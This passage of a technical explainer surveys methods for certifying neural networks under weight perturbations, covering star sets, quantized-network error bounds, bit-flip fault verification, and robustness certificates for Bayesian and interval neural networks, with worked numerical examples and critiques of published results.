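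The norm product's advantage is its simplicity. Tsai and colleagues built it into a loss function, so that training makes the network less sensitive to changes in its weights. They note that training with the certificate from Weng's team would require an extra optimisation routine. They also extend their bound to changes in several or all layers.

### Star sets

IBP and CROWN both lose track of some of the connections between units when the weights are intervals. *Star sets* preserve more of them. A star set is a region of the form

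x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is a fixed centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the α's are variables that must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For example, take the centre (0, 0), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the conditions that neither variable is negative and that their sum is at most 1. The result is a triangle. The smallest box around it is a square with twice the area.

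Zubair and colleagues' ModelStar method uses these variables to represent changes in the weights. If the vector z entering a layer is known and the weight from input j to unit i changes by αᵢⱼ, the weighted sum at unit i changes by αᵢⱼzⱼ. This is linear in αᵢⱼ because zⱼ is fixed, so the star set contains exactly the outputs that the layer can produce.

If the later layers have fixed weights, they multiply the centre and the directions by their weight matrices but don't change the variables, so terms that share a variable can cancel. The earlier network makes two copies of a unit and subtracts one from the other. Both copies depend on the same variable, so the star set for the output contains only 0, whereas IBP gave [−0.2, 0.2].

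A ReLU that could be on or off bends the region, so the method encloses the result in a slightly larger star set. At the end, it finds the smallest possible margin by minimising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. This is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly.

ModelStar is no longer exact when the weights of two layers can vary. The later layer then multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain activations, which is the main difficulty in handling weight uncertainty. As with affine arithmetic, these products are not linear, so ModelStar has to enclose them in a larger set.

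Star sets can also describe weights that move together, which a weight box can't do. VeriVITAL's software documentation, *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)*, gives an example in which a single disturbance affects every weight in a row. For the earlier pair of weights that always stay equal, a star set with one shared variable would show that their difference is always 0.

In *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks*, Bondalakunta and Prabhakar developed a related structure, the *interval star set*, for networks whose weights and biases are all intervals. If every interval is a single number, their method becomes ordinary star-set verification.

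In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) compared ModelStar with the bounds of Weng's and Tsai's teams. NNV3 is the latest version of a verification toolbox and includes ModelStar. The test network classified handwritten digits from MNIST and had five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 units. The team changed the weights of one layer at a time by up to 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.4% of that layer's weight range, which correspond to the rounding errors of 10-, 9-, 8- and 7-bit storage. For example, 8 bits give 256 steps across the range, and rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, or about 0.2% of the range.

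When the weights in one of the later layers were perturbed by 0.2%, ModelStar certified 69 of 100 images, while the method from Weng's team certified 13. ModelStar matched or beat both older methods throughout the test. Zubair and colleagues report that it verifies "up to 60% more samples" than existing methods, presumably meaning percentage points, since 69 is more than five times 13.

These results don't certify an 8-bit network, because quantization rounds the weights in all the layers and the test perturbed the weights of only one layer at a time. Perturbing several layers, or a very wide one, adds many variables to the star set and makes the linear programs slower to solve. ModelStar also doesn't model chips that round the results of their arithmetic as well as the weights. The images it couldn't certify may still be safe.

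There is little independent evidence on how these methods compare. The ModelStar comparison comes from a team that includes ModelStar's developers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the main competition for neural network verifiers, which scored 13 tools on 30 benchmarks. It describes 23 of the benchmarks, and none of these lets the weights vary. NNV came fifth in the main track, but the problems in that track were about uncertain inputs.

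### Comparing a quantized network with the original

When a quantized network already exists but its input can vary, there may be too many inputs to check by running the network on each one. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) instead takes a range of inputs and an error bound, and tries to prove that the outputs of the original and quantized networks differ by no more than that bound on any input in the range. It allows for rounding of the inputs, weights and activations.

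One way to bound the difference is to compute an output interval for each network and subtract one from the other. But this subtraction ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input, which is called the dependency problem. Suppose the original network is a single neuron with a weight of 1.03, the quantized weight is 1, and the input x lies in [0, 1]. The original output lies in [0, 1.03] and the quantized output in [0, 1]. Subtracting the first interval from the second gives [−1.03, 1]. The true difference is x − 1.03x = −0.03x, which lies in [−0.03, 0], so the computed interval is about 68 times too wide.

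QEBVerif instead computes an interval for the difference itself at every unit, layer by layer. Let h be an activation in the original network and ĥ the matching activation in the quantized one, and let v and v̂ be the weights that multiply them. The difference between the two products is

v̂ĥ − vh = v̂(ĥ − h) + (v̂ − v)h

The first term on the right carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of rounding this weight. Both are small if the rounding errors are small. If the neuron above feeds a second one whose weight of 0.52 rounds to 0.5, the formula gives

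0.5 × [−0.03, 0] + (−0.02) × [0, 1.03] = [−0.0356, 0]

which is exact. Subtracting separate intervals would give about [−0.54, 0.5].

Rounding the activations complicates this calculation. Each rounded activation adds its own error, and the chip can only store activations up to a maximum value, so a quantized unit can be cut off at that maximum as well as at zero. Zhang, Song and Sun count six possible patterns for the range of a quantized unit and three for an ordinary ReLU, which makes 18 combinations, compared with nine in earlier methods that only allowed for rounded weights. In a small example with 4-bit numbers, rounding only the weights caused a maximum error of about 0.044, and rounding the activations too raised it to 0.067.

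This difference analysis has two versions. One uses plain intervals, and the other keeps linear expressions for the differences, which is usually more accurate but slower. Either version can fail to prove a true bound, in which case QEBVerif writes both networks as a mixed-integer program (MIP), with whole-number variables for whether each ReLU is on or off and how each activation rounds. It also gives the solver the difference intervals it has already found, which leaves fewer possibilities to search. The MIP describes both networks exactly, so the combined method is sound and complete if the solver has enough time to finish.

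Zhang, Song and Sun tested QEBVerif on MNIST networks and on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The networks had between 310 and 4,890 neurons and used 4 to 10 bits for their weights and activations. Both versions of the difference analysis were much more accurate than subtracting separate intervals and proved many more cases without the MIP. The MIP then settled many of the cases that the difference analysis left open. The difference intervals became narrower as the number of bits increased.

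For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds only the error in the logit of the class that the original network predicts. Even a very small error in that logit doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same, because rounding might also raise another class's logit. To certify the prediction, you would need to bound the change in the margin.

### Flipped bits in stored weights

Chips usually store whole numbers in *two's complement*. In an 8-bit number, the top bit is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 30 is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2, so the chip stores it as 00011110. Flipping the top bit gives 10011110, which is 30 − 128 = −98. Flipping one of the other seven bits gives 94, 62, 14, 22, 26, 28 or 31. The smallest interval that contains all eight results is [−98, 94]. It contains 193 whole numbers, 185 of which no single flip can produce.

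The chip recovers the weight by multiplying the stored number by the step s, so flipping the top bit moves the weight by 128 steps, 256 times as far as rounding can. In the two-layer example, the second output weight is −1, which an 8-bit chip stores as −127. Flipping its top bit gives 1, so the weight becomes about 0.008 and the output changes from about −1 to about 0.51. This one flipped bit reverses the output's sign, even though the output keeps its sign when all six weights move by less than 1/6.

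*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that either proves that no allowed set of bit flips can break a requirement or finds the weights where a flip could. The threat model limits how many weights and biases can be faulty (one in total by default) and how many bits can flip in each. The requirement can cover a range of inputs, such as every image close to a given one.

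The simplest way to check a network against memory faults is to build each faulty version and verify it separately. A small MNIST classifier with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 30 units and 10 outputs has 23,860 weights and biases. If each is stored in 8 bits, there are 190,880 ways to flip a single bit. If up to four bits can flip in the same weight, there are almost 3.9 million faulty networks. If one bit can flip in each of two different weights, there are about 18 billion.

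BFAVerifier avoids building these networks one at a time. It replaces a weight with an interval that contains all its possible faulty values, then bounds the output for the whole interval. The saving increases with the number of flips, because the interval can never be wider than the range of numbers that 8 bits can store. For a stored weight of 30:

| Flips allowed | Possible faulty values | Smallest interval | Whole numbers in the interval |
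|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | [−98, 94] | 193 |
| up to 2 | 36 | [−114, 126] | 241 |
| up to 3 | 92 | [−122, 127] | 250 |
| up to 4 | 162 | [−126, 127] | 254 |

BFAVerifier bounds the output with SymPoly, which adds rules for interval weights to DeepPoly, a method similar to CROWN. If the bounds satisfy the requirement, every faulty value of that weight is harmless.

A wide interval can make these bounds too loose, especially when one faulty value is far from the rest. BFAVerifier can divide the interval into smaller ones and check each separately. With one flip, for example, −98 can be checked alone and the other seven values fit into [14, 94], which reduces the whole numbers covered from 193 to 82. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tried a binary search over the intervals and proved more cases with it.

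If SymPoly still can't prove the requirement, BFAVerifier uses a MIP. The MIP can be exact because a faulty weight has only finitely many possible values, and integer variables can select one of them. An ordinary weight interval contains infinitely many values, so multiplying the weight by an uncertain activation gives a product of two continuous variables, which a MIP's linear constraints can't represent exactly. Completeness is therefore easier to achieve for bit flips than for small changes to all the weights, even though a flip changes a weight much more.

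The tests used MNIST and ACAS Xu networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, 4- to 8-bit weights and one to four flipped bits. SymPoly was up to 30 times as fast as running DeepPoly on each faulty network separately, and it proved a similar number of cases, including some that DeepPoly couldn't. The MIP settled many of the cases that SymPoly left undecided, and BFAVerifier proved most of the networks in the benchmark safe from the flips it considered.

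These proofs apply to chips that store the weights as whole numbers but calculate with floating-point numbers, so they don't cover the rounding on chips that calculate entirely in whole numbers. Bit flips in weights stored as floating-point numbers would be much harder to certify. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit 0.5 gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and an interval that includes both values would usually give a bound too loose to prove anything. Under the default threat model, a proof covers only one faulty weight at a time, so flips in two different weights could still change the prediction.

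## How do weight boxes certify a Bayesian neural network?

A *Bayesian neural network* (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. If every network in a weight box is safe, the probability of drawing weights inside the box is a lower bound on the probability of drawing a safe network.

Training a BNN starts from a *prior*, a distribution over the weights that the designer chooses before using any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each weight vector by the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the training labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a realistic network, so practitioners approximate it. *Variational inference* usually fits an independent normal distribution for each weight, with its own mean and standard deviation.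 *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) produces a finite list of weight vectors that behave roughly like samples from the posterior.

The certificates in this section all apply to the approximate posterior. If variational inference gives a distribution that is too narrow, a certified probability of 95% is still correct for that distribution, but the probability under the true posterior could be much lower.

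### Two kinds of robustness

A BNN predicts by averaging its networks' outputs, weighted by the posterior. A BNN classifier averages the class probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. We can therefore ask whether the individual networks are safe or whether the averaged prediction is. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) defines a property for each question. Let T be a region of inputs, such as all images close to a given one, and let S be the set of acceptable outputs.

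- *Probabilistic robustness*, written P_safe, is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives an output in S for every input in T.
- *Decision robustness* holds if the BNN's averaged prediction is in S for every input in T.

A BNN can have either property without the other. Suppose the posterior consists of three equally likely networks and T contains three images of a "seven". Each network confidently misclassifies a different image. No network classifies all three correctly, so P_safe is 0. But two of the three networks classify each image correctly, so the average probability of "seven" is about 2/3 for every image and the decision is robust.

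Suppose there are two classes. Throughout T, 60% of the networks give the right class a probability of 0.51, and the other 40% give it 0.01. P_safe is then 60%, but the average probability of the right class is 0.31, so the BNN predicts the wrong class throughout T.

Decision robustness is the relevant property if the deployed system uses the averaged prediction. P_safe is more useful if the system draws a single network from the posterior, or if we want to know how much the networks agree.

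### Adding up safe boxes

The 2020 method of Wicker and colleagues computes a lower bound on P_safe as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight move up or down by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation.
3. Pass the weight box and the input region through the network together, using either IBP or linear bounds, to get bounds on the output.
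4. Keep the box if these bounds lie entirely inside S, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat many times, then add up the posterior probability inside the boxes that remain, counting any overlap only once.

Every network in these boxes is safe, so their total probability can't exceed P_safe. Random sampling only determines where the boxes go, so the proof still holds. Unlucky samples give a lower bound that is correct but too low to be useful.

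The probability inside a box is its *posterior mass*. If the weights are independent and normal, and weight j has mean μⱼ, standard deviation σⱼ and an interval from lⱼ to uⱼ, then

mass = product over j of ½ [erf((uⱼ − μⱼ) / (σⱼ√2)) − erf((lⱼ − μⱼ) / (σⱼ√2))]

where erf is the *error function*, a standard function for areas under the bell curve. Each factor is the probability that one weight lies in its interval. If the weights are correlated, the mass is no longer a simple product and needs numerical integration.

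For the single neuron y = wx, suppose the posterior for w is normal with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The input can be anything in [1.9, 2.1], and the output must stay between 2 and 3. Each box extends one standard deviation on either side of a sampled weight.

| Sampled w | Box | Output bounds | Result | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | [1.15, 1.35] | [2.19, 2.84] | keep | 62.5% |
| 1.17 | [1.07, 1.27] | [2.03, 2.67] | keep | 66.1% |
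| 1.35 | [1.25, 1.45] | [2.38, 3.05] | discard | – |

The two passing boxes together cover [1.07, 1.35], which has a probability of 83.6%. In this small example we can also find P_safe exactly. The neuron is safe when w lies between about 1.053 and 1.429, so P_safe is 91.9%. The method misses some of this probability because it discards the whole box [1.25, 1.45], although most of it is safe.

### Unsafe boxes and overlaps

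The 2023 paper by Wicker and colleagues adds an upper bound on P_safe. If every network in a box breaks the requirement on at least one input, none of that box's mass counts toward P_safe. Subtracting the total mass of such boxes from 1 therefore gives the bound.

One bad input is enough to prove that a box is unsafe. The method runs an adversarial attack on the sampled network to find an input that breaks the requirement, then computes output bounds for the whole weight box at that input. If the bounds lie entirely outside S, every network in the box fails on that input. For the neuron, suppose the sampled weight is 0.95 and the attack finds x = 1.9. The box [0.85, 1.05] then gives outputs in [1.615, 1.995], which are all below 2. The box's mass is 6.7%, so P_safe is at most 93.3%.

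When boxes overlap, their masses can't simply be added. For the neuron, the two safe boxes would total 128.6%, which is impossible for a probability. The 2023 paper handles overlaps with *Bonferroni inequalities*, which add and subtract the masses of intersections. The simplest lower bound adds the masses of all the boxes and subtracts the mass of every pairwise overlap. The overlap of two boxes is itself a box, so the error-function formula applies to it. For the neuron, this gives 62.5% + 66.1% − 45.0% = 83.6%, which is exact. With three or more boxes, the result may be too low because it subtracts too much wherever three boxes overlap, but it is never too high.

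The 2020 method merges overlapping boxes instead. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) found in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the published code did this incorrectly. For each weight, it took the union of the boxes' intervals and found the probability of that union, then multiplied these probabilities. Suppose the safe boxes for two weights are the squares [0, 1] × [0, 1] and [2, 3] × [2, 3]. Each weight can then be in [0, 1] or [2, 3], so the code also counts the squares [0, 1] × [2, 3] and [2, 3] × [0, 1], which the method never checked. Ten separate boxes over 1,000 weights can give 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, of which the method has checked only ten.

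Batten and colleagues conclude that the 2020 paper's algorithm is correct but the probabilities it reports are large overestimates. To make sure, they asked two machine learning researchers to check the code without telling them it might contain an error, and both found the same error.

### Bounding the averaged decision

To certify the decision, the 2023 method bounds the average probability of each class. It again places boxes around sampled weights, but it keeps all of them, because even a network that gives the wrong answer contributes to the average. For each box, it finds the lowest probability that any network in the box gives the class for any input in T. Then

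lower bound on the average = sum over the boxes of (mass × lowest class probability)

The lower bound assumes the worst case outside the boxes, where the posterior contributes zero. The upper bound uses the highest class probability in each box and assumes a probability of 1 everywhere else.

For example, suppose two separate boxes hold 60% and 30% of the posterior. If the class probability is between 0.9 and 1 in the larger box and between 0.7 and 0.9 in the smaller, the average over the posterior is at least 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75 and at most 0.6 + 0.27 + 0.1 = 0.97, because the class probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1 in the remaining 10%. A lower bound above 0.5 certifies the class, since no other class can have a higher average. With several classes, a class is also certified if its lower bound exceeds the upper bounds on all the others.

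The upper bounds can also certify that a BNN is uncertain. If no class can have an average probability above some threshold anywhere in T, an attacker can't get a confident prediction by slightly changing a meaningless image.

Regression is harder because a network's output has no natural minimum or maximum, so the formula has no finite worst value to use for any part of the posterior outside the boxes. A normal distribution extends forever, so a finite number of bounded boxes always leaves some of it uncovered.

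### Why more weights make boxes less useful

An interval of three standard deviations either side of the mean holds 99.73% of a normal distribution. For a network with 1,000 independent weights, the probability that every weight falls within its interval is 0.9973^1000, or about 6.7%. A box of this width can therefore certify a probability of at most about 6.7%, even when it is centred on the mean, which is the best position. Widening the intervals to four standard deviations raises this limit to about 94%.

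| Distance from mean (standard deviations) | 1 weight | 1,000 weights | 100,000 weights | 1,000,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.73% | 6.7% | about 10⁻¹¹⁷ | about 10⁻¹¹⁷⁴ |
| 4 | 99.994% | 94% | 0.18% | about 10⁻²⁸ |
| 5 | 99.99994% | 99.9% | 94% | 56% |
| 6 | over 99.9999% | over 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.8% |

Adding more boxes of the same size helps very little, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights, as Batten and colleagues note. A box around a random sample also holds much less probability than one around the mean, because many of its intervals are off-centre. With 1,000 weights and intervals of three standard deviations, a box around a random sample has an average mass of about 10⁻¹⁵. Even if they never overlapped, a trillion such boxes would together hold only about 0.1% on average. Wicker and colleagues (2023) estimate that the number of samples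 needs to grow only with the square of the number of hidden neurons, which looks far too optimistic for boxes of a fixed width.

Six standard deviations per weight are enough even for a million weights, as the table shows, but a box that wide is hard to certify. Every network in it has to be safe, including those in which all the weights move in the worst direction at once. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and every weight has a standard deviation of 0.001. When the weights vary independently, most of their changes cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of only about 0.03. A box of four standard deviations per weight lets the sum move by 4, which is about 126 times the sum's own standard deviation. The posterior almost never produces a sum near that extreme. IBP is exact for this unit, so better bound propagation wouldn't help. The difficulty comes from using a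 box to enclose a distribution whose mass lies mostly away from the corners.

Boxes therefore work best when the posterior is very narrow. In the six MNIST networks that Batten and colleagues took from the 2020 paper, the weights have standard deviations of about 0.00001, so even a box of ten standard deviations lets each weight move by only 0.0001. Such a BNN has little uncertainty in its weights and is close to an ordinary network with fixed weights.

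### Reported results

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues tested a BNN that warns pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It had one hidden layer of 512 units. They reported lower bounds on P_safe between 0.97 and 0.9999 for four requirements, using 2,000 to 10,500 samples for each. IBP took 26 to 136 seconds, while the linear bounds took about five times as long but gave slightly higher probabilities. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 units, the average lower bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks.

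These figures came from the code with the merging error. After Batten and colleagues corrected the code and searched for the best box width, the average lower bound was 22% for MNIST networks with two layers of 512 units and 0% for those with two layers of 1,024 units, which have about 1.9 million weights. They did not rerun the aircraft tests.

In the more extensive 2023 experiments, Wicker and colleagues divided the inputs of a horizontal collision avoidance system made up of 40 BNNs into about 1.8 million regions. They reported that P_safe was above 0.98 in 74% of the regions and below 0.05 in about 21%. Calculating all the lower and upper bounds took 61 hours on parallel hardware, at about half a second each. They also tested a two-class network with 471,000 parameters on German traffic signs. They reported a certified correct decision for 53.8% of 250 images with pixel changes of up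 to 2/255, and certified uncertainty for 398 of 400 images of random noise. Each certificate took about 34 seconds.

The results for normal posteriors don't follow from the mass formula at the settings in the paper. Each collision-avoidance network has four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs, which gives 1,255 weights and biases. The certificates used five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations. Each box holds at most 0.9876¹²⁵⁵, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, of the posterior mass, so all five hold less than a millionth. That is too little to prove that P_safe is above 0.98, and unsafe boxes of the same size can't prove that it is below 0.05.

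| 2023 experiment | Weights and biases | Boxes per certificate | Most that the boxes can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 1,255 | 5 of ±2.5 standard deviations | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Strength of concrete | 1,001 | 10 of ±2 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| MNIST, 128 hidden units | 101,770 | 5 of ±2.5 | below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ |
| Traffic signs | 471,000 | 3 of ±3 | below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ |

The decision bounds have the same problem. If the boxes hold almost none of the posterior, the lower bound on every class probability is almost 0 and the upper bound is almost 1. The boxes may have been much wider than the paper reports, or the code may have calculated their mass in another way. The correction by Batten's team doesn't settle this, because it concerns the 2020 code. Relying on these percentages would be unwise until someone explains the difference.

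This objection doesn't apply to the HMC results. An HMC posterior is a finite list of networks, so each box can shrink to a single point without losing any mass, and checking every network on the list covers the whole posterior. For collision avoidance, the upper and lower bounds on the class probability differed by 0.11 on average, and each calculation took 0.073 seconds. However, these certificates cover only the networks on the list, and a longer HMC run would add others.

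### Growing the boxes

The 2020 method uses the same box width for every input, although some inputs are much easier to certify than others. Batten and colleagues instead start with a small box around each sample, widen it in steps until the output bounds no longer satisfy the requirement, and keep the last box that passed. They call this *pure iterative expansion*. If the starting box is the same size as the fixed box, the resulting lower bound on P_safe is never worse than the fixed method's from the same samples.

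The paper also tries *gradient-guided* expansion, which calculates how the margin changes as each weight changes. It extends the box further in directions that raise the margin or leave it unchanged, and less far in directions that lower it. For example, a weight that feeds an inactive ReLU unit can move some distance without affecting the output. The paper claims that this version is never worse than the fixed method either. But its starting box is larger than the fixed box, so it could fail a check that the fixed box passes.

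The comparison allowed each method the same number of bound calculations per image and averaged the lower bounds on P_safe over 50 MNIST images:

| Hidden layers | Weights and biases | Pixel change | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Gradient-guided boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 407,000 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 50 | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
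| 2 × 256 | 269,000 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 × 512 | 670,000 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 × 1,024 | 1,864,000 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Growing the boxes helped most in networks with one hidden layer. Following the gradient usually added only a few percentage points, but occasionally far more. For one CIFAR-10 image, it raised the lower bound from 36.5% to 97.8%. Calculating the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time.

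Most images were either very easy or almost impossible to certify. In the network with one layer of 256 units, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a lower bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. The mass formula probably explains part of this. For a network of that size, a box that extends four standard deviations either side of the mean has a mass of about 0.0003%, while one that extends six has a mass of 99.96%, so a small difference in how far the box can grow can move the bound from near 0% to near 100%.

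*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also adds up the probabilities of safe and unsafe boxes, but for networks with fixed weights and random inputs. It splits the input space into boxes using regression trees that account for the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then checks each box with CROWN. This worked much better than uniform sampling. A similar search might place weight boxes more efficiently, but a BNN usually has far more weights than inputs, and splitting the boxes wouldn't remove the exponential growth in their number.

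### Averaging or sampling instead

In *BNN-DP*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) certify the averaged decision without weight boxes. They argue that dividing the weight space is practical only for small networks or narrow posteriors. Their method averages over each layer's weights before bounding the result, so random changes in different weights can cancel. In the earlier unit with 1,000 inputs, the sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and a standard formula gives its ReLU's average output. The extreme sums at ±4 barely affect that average.

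For a whole network, let Vₖ(z) be the average final prediction if layer k outputs z. In a network with L layers, the method starts at the last layer and works backwards:

V_{L−1}(z) = average over W_L and b_L of softmax(W_L z + b_L)

Vₖ₋₁(z) = average over Wₖ and bₖ of Vₖ(ReLU(Wₖz + bₖ))

Each step averages over the weights of only one layer, which requires the weights of different layers to be independent. The last step gives V₀(x), the BNN's averaged prediction for the input x. These functions are too complicated to calculate exactly, so BNN-DP encloses each one between two functions made of straight pieces, then uses them to bound V₀ over the whole input region. The method is a form of *dynamic programming*, which solves a large problem as a sequence of smaller ones.

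On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, Adams and colleagues report that BNN-DP's certified lower bounds were 93% better on average than those from a 2021 method by Berrada and others, and that BNN-DP was about 1,000 times as fast. BNN-DP also accepts an ordinary normal posterior, while the older method requires every weight to lie in a finite range. But BNN-DP bounds the average prediction, not P_safe, so it can't replace safe boxes for every purpose.

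We can estimate P_safe without boxes by drawing networks from the posterior and verifying each one with its weights fixed, as in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 networks are enough to estimate P_safe to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many weights the BNN has. This estimate isn't a sound bound, because there is up to a 1% chance that its error is larger than one percentage point. But for a BNN with hundreds of thousands of weights, it can be far more informative than a sound lower bound of zero.

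## Can interval weights express what a model does not know?

An *interval neural network* (INN) learns an interval for each weight instead of a single value. Given an ordinary input, it outputs an interval, and its designers treat the width of that interval as a measure of uncertainty. The weight box is fitted to the data during training, whereas for rounding or memory faults it is known in advance.

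*CreINNs* (Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues, 2024) traces interval weights back to work by Ishibuchi and others in 1993 and by Garczarczyk in 2000. Ishibuchi's team used them for fuzzy regression, where the data are vague quantities such as "about 20". A fuzzy number like this is in effect a set of nested intervals, so a network that handles intervals can process it one interval at a time. Garczarczyk used interval weights to approximate functions whose values are intervals. In both cases, the data themselves were imprecise. Later work applied the same networks to ordinary data and used the intervals to represent possible errors in the model.

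### Widening a trained network

Oala, Heiss and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks*, start from a trained network. They set both ends of each weight's interval to the trained value, then use gradient descent to move the ends apart. The interval must always contain the original weight, so the output interval always contains the original prediction. If L(x) and U(x) are the lower and upper ends of the output interval, training minimises

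loss = sum over examples (x, y) of max(y − U(x), 0)² + max(L(x) − y, 0)² + β(U(x) − L(x))

The first two terms are zero if the target y lies inside the interval. Otherwise, one of them equals the squared distance from y to the nearer end. With these terms alone, the intervals could grow until they covered every possible target. The third term prevents this by adding a penalty of β for each unit of width.

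The neuron y = wx with a trained weight of 1.2 outputs 2.4 when x = 2. Suppose the targets at this input are 2, 2.4 and 2.8, equally often, and β = 0.1. The loss is lowest when the targets overshoot U by β/2 = 0.05 on average. Only a third of the targets lie above U, so U must be 0.15 below 2.8, at 2.65. By symmetry L is 2.15, and the weight interval is [1.075, 1.325]. The output interval contains only a third of the targets. A smaller β moves the ends closer to 2 and 2.8, but they never reach those values because the average overshoot has to stay above zero.

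Oala and colleagues prove a coverage bound for a wider interval, with an extra margin of λβ on each side:

P(L(x) − λβ < y < U(x) + λβ) ≥ 1 − 1/λ

The proof uses Markov's inequality. The overshoot is never negative and averages β/2, so it reaches λβ with probability at most 1/(2λ). Adding the same bound for the lower end gives 1/λ. A 90% guarantee requires λ = 10, which widens the neuron's interval to [1.15, 3.65].

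This bound assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero, and it holds only for data distributed like the training data. The main text states the bound for each input, but the proof in the appendix shows it only on average over inputs. The bound could therefore hold on average and still fail for an unusual kind of input.

### Blurred signals and CT scans

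The first test was to recover a signal of 512 values from a blurred copy. The intervals contained 89% of the true values, but Oala and colleagues don't say whether those values came from the training or the test data.

The second test used CT scans with a 30-degree range of angles missing, which leaves streaks in the image. A trained network removed the streaks, and the INN gave an interval for each pixel's value. Intervals can grow exponentially in very deep networks, which can make training unstable. In this test, only the last twelve layers had interval weights. The data came from ten patients, eight for training and one for testing. On the test patient, the intervals contained 76% of the true pixel values, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points over four training runs.

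The paper compares the INN with two other methods. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. ProbOut trains a network to output a variance along with each prediction. Each method's score is the correlation between its uncertainty and the actual error, divided by the network's mean squared error.

| Method | Score | Mean squared error | Cost, in ordinary runs |
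|---|---|---|---|
| INN | 2,211 ± 403 | 0.00074 | about 2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2,170 ± 513 | 0.00074 | 128 |
| ProbOut | 190 ± 28 | 0.0067 | slightly over 1 |

The INN's lead over dropout is much smaller than the variation between runs, so its main advantage here is that it needs less computation. ProbOut's low score probably reflects its poor reconstructions more than its uncertainty estimates, because the score divides by squared error, and ProbOut's squared error was nine times as high.

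Unlike a variance, an interval can also indicate whether a prediction is likely to be too high or too low. If the original prediction lies near the bottom of its interval, the true value is more likely to be above the prediction than below it. On the CT scans, guesses about the direction of the error based on this were right 57% of the time, rising to 72% for the pixels with the most lopsided intervals. In the signal test, adding noise to the inputs and targets widened the intervals. Dropout didn't detect this noise, because the network had learned to predict the average and did so consistently.

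### Sets of class probabilities

This loss doesn't suit classification. A label assigns probability 1 to the true class and 0 to every other class, so an interval that only has to contain the label can shrink to a point. Wang and colleagues instead designed the *credal-set interval neural network* (CreINN), which turns intervals on the logits into intervals on the class probabilities.

Applying the softmax function to all the lower ends and then to all the upper ends doesn't work. In Wang's example, three classes have logits in [0, 1], [−1, 0] and [1, 3]. The lower ends give the first class a probability of 0.24 and the upper ends give it 0.11, so the "lower bound" is above the "upper bound". CreINNs use the following formula instead, where aₖ is the lower end of class k's logit and mⱼ is the midpoint of class j's:

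lower probability of k = exp(aₖ) / (exp(aₖ) + sum over j ≠ k of exp(mⱼ))

The upper probability uses the upper end of class k's logit interval in place of aₖ. In the example, the probability intervals are [0.11, 0.25], [0.04, 0.10] and [0.55, 0.90]. The three probabilities must add up to 1, which narrows the last interval to [0.65, 0.85]. All the probability distributions within these limits form a *credal set*, a convex set of distributions.

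Wang and colleagues use the credal set to separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as two classes that sometimes look identical, and more data won't remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data can reduce it. Both measures use Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely:

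- total uncertainty = highest entropy in the credal set
- aleatoric uncertainty = lowest entropy in the credal set
- epistemic uncertainty = the difference between them

In the example, the distribution with the highest entropy is (0.25, 0.10, 0.65), at 1.24 bits. The one with the lowest is (0.11, 0.04, 0.85), at 0.74 bits. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference, about 0.5 bits.

To predict a class, a CreINN picks the point that lies the same fraction of the way along every interval and whose probabilities add up to 1. Here it is halfway along, at about (0.18, 0.07, 0.75). Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss at this point. Unlike Oala's loss, this loss has no term for coverage or width, so nothing in it directly makes the intervals wider where data are scarce. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the widths measure uncertainty.

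### CreINNs against Bayesian networks and ensembles

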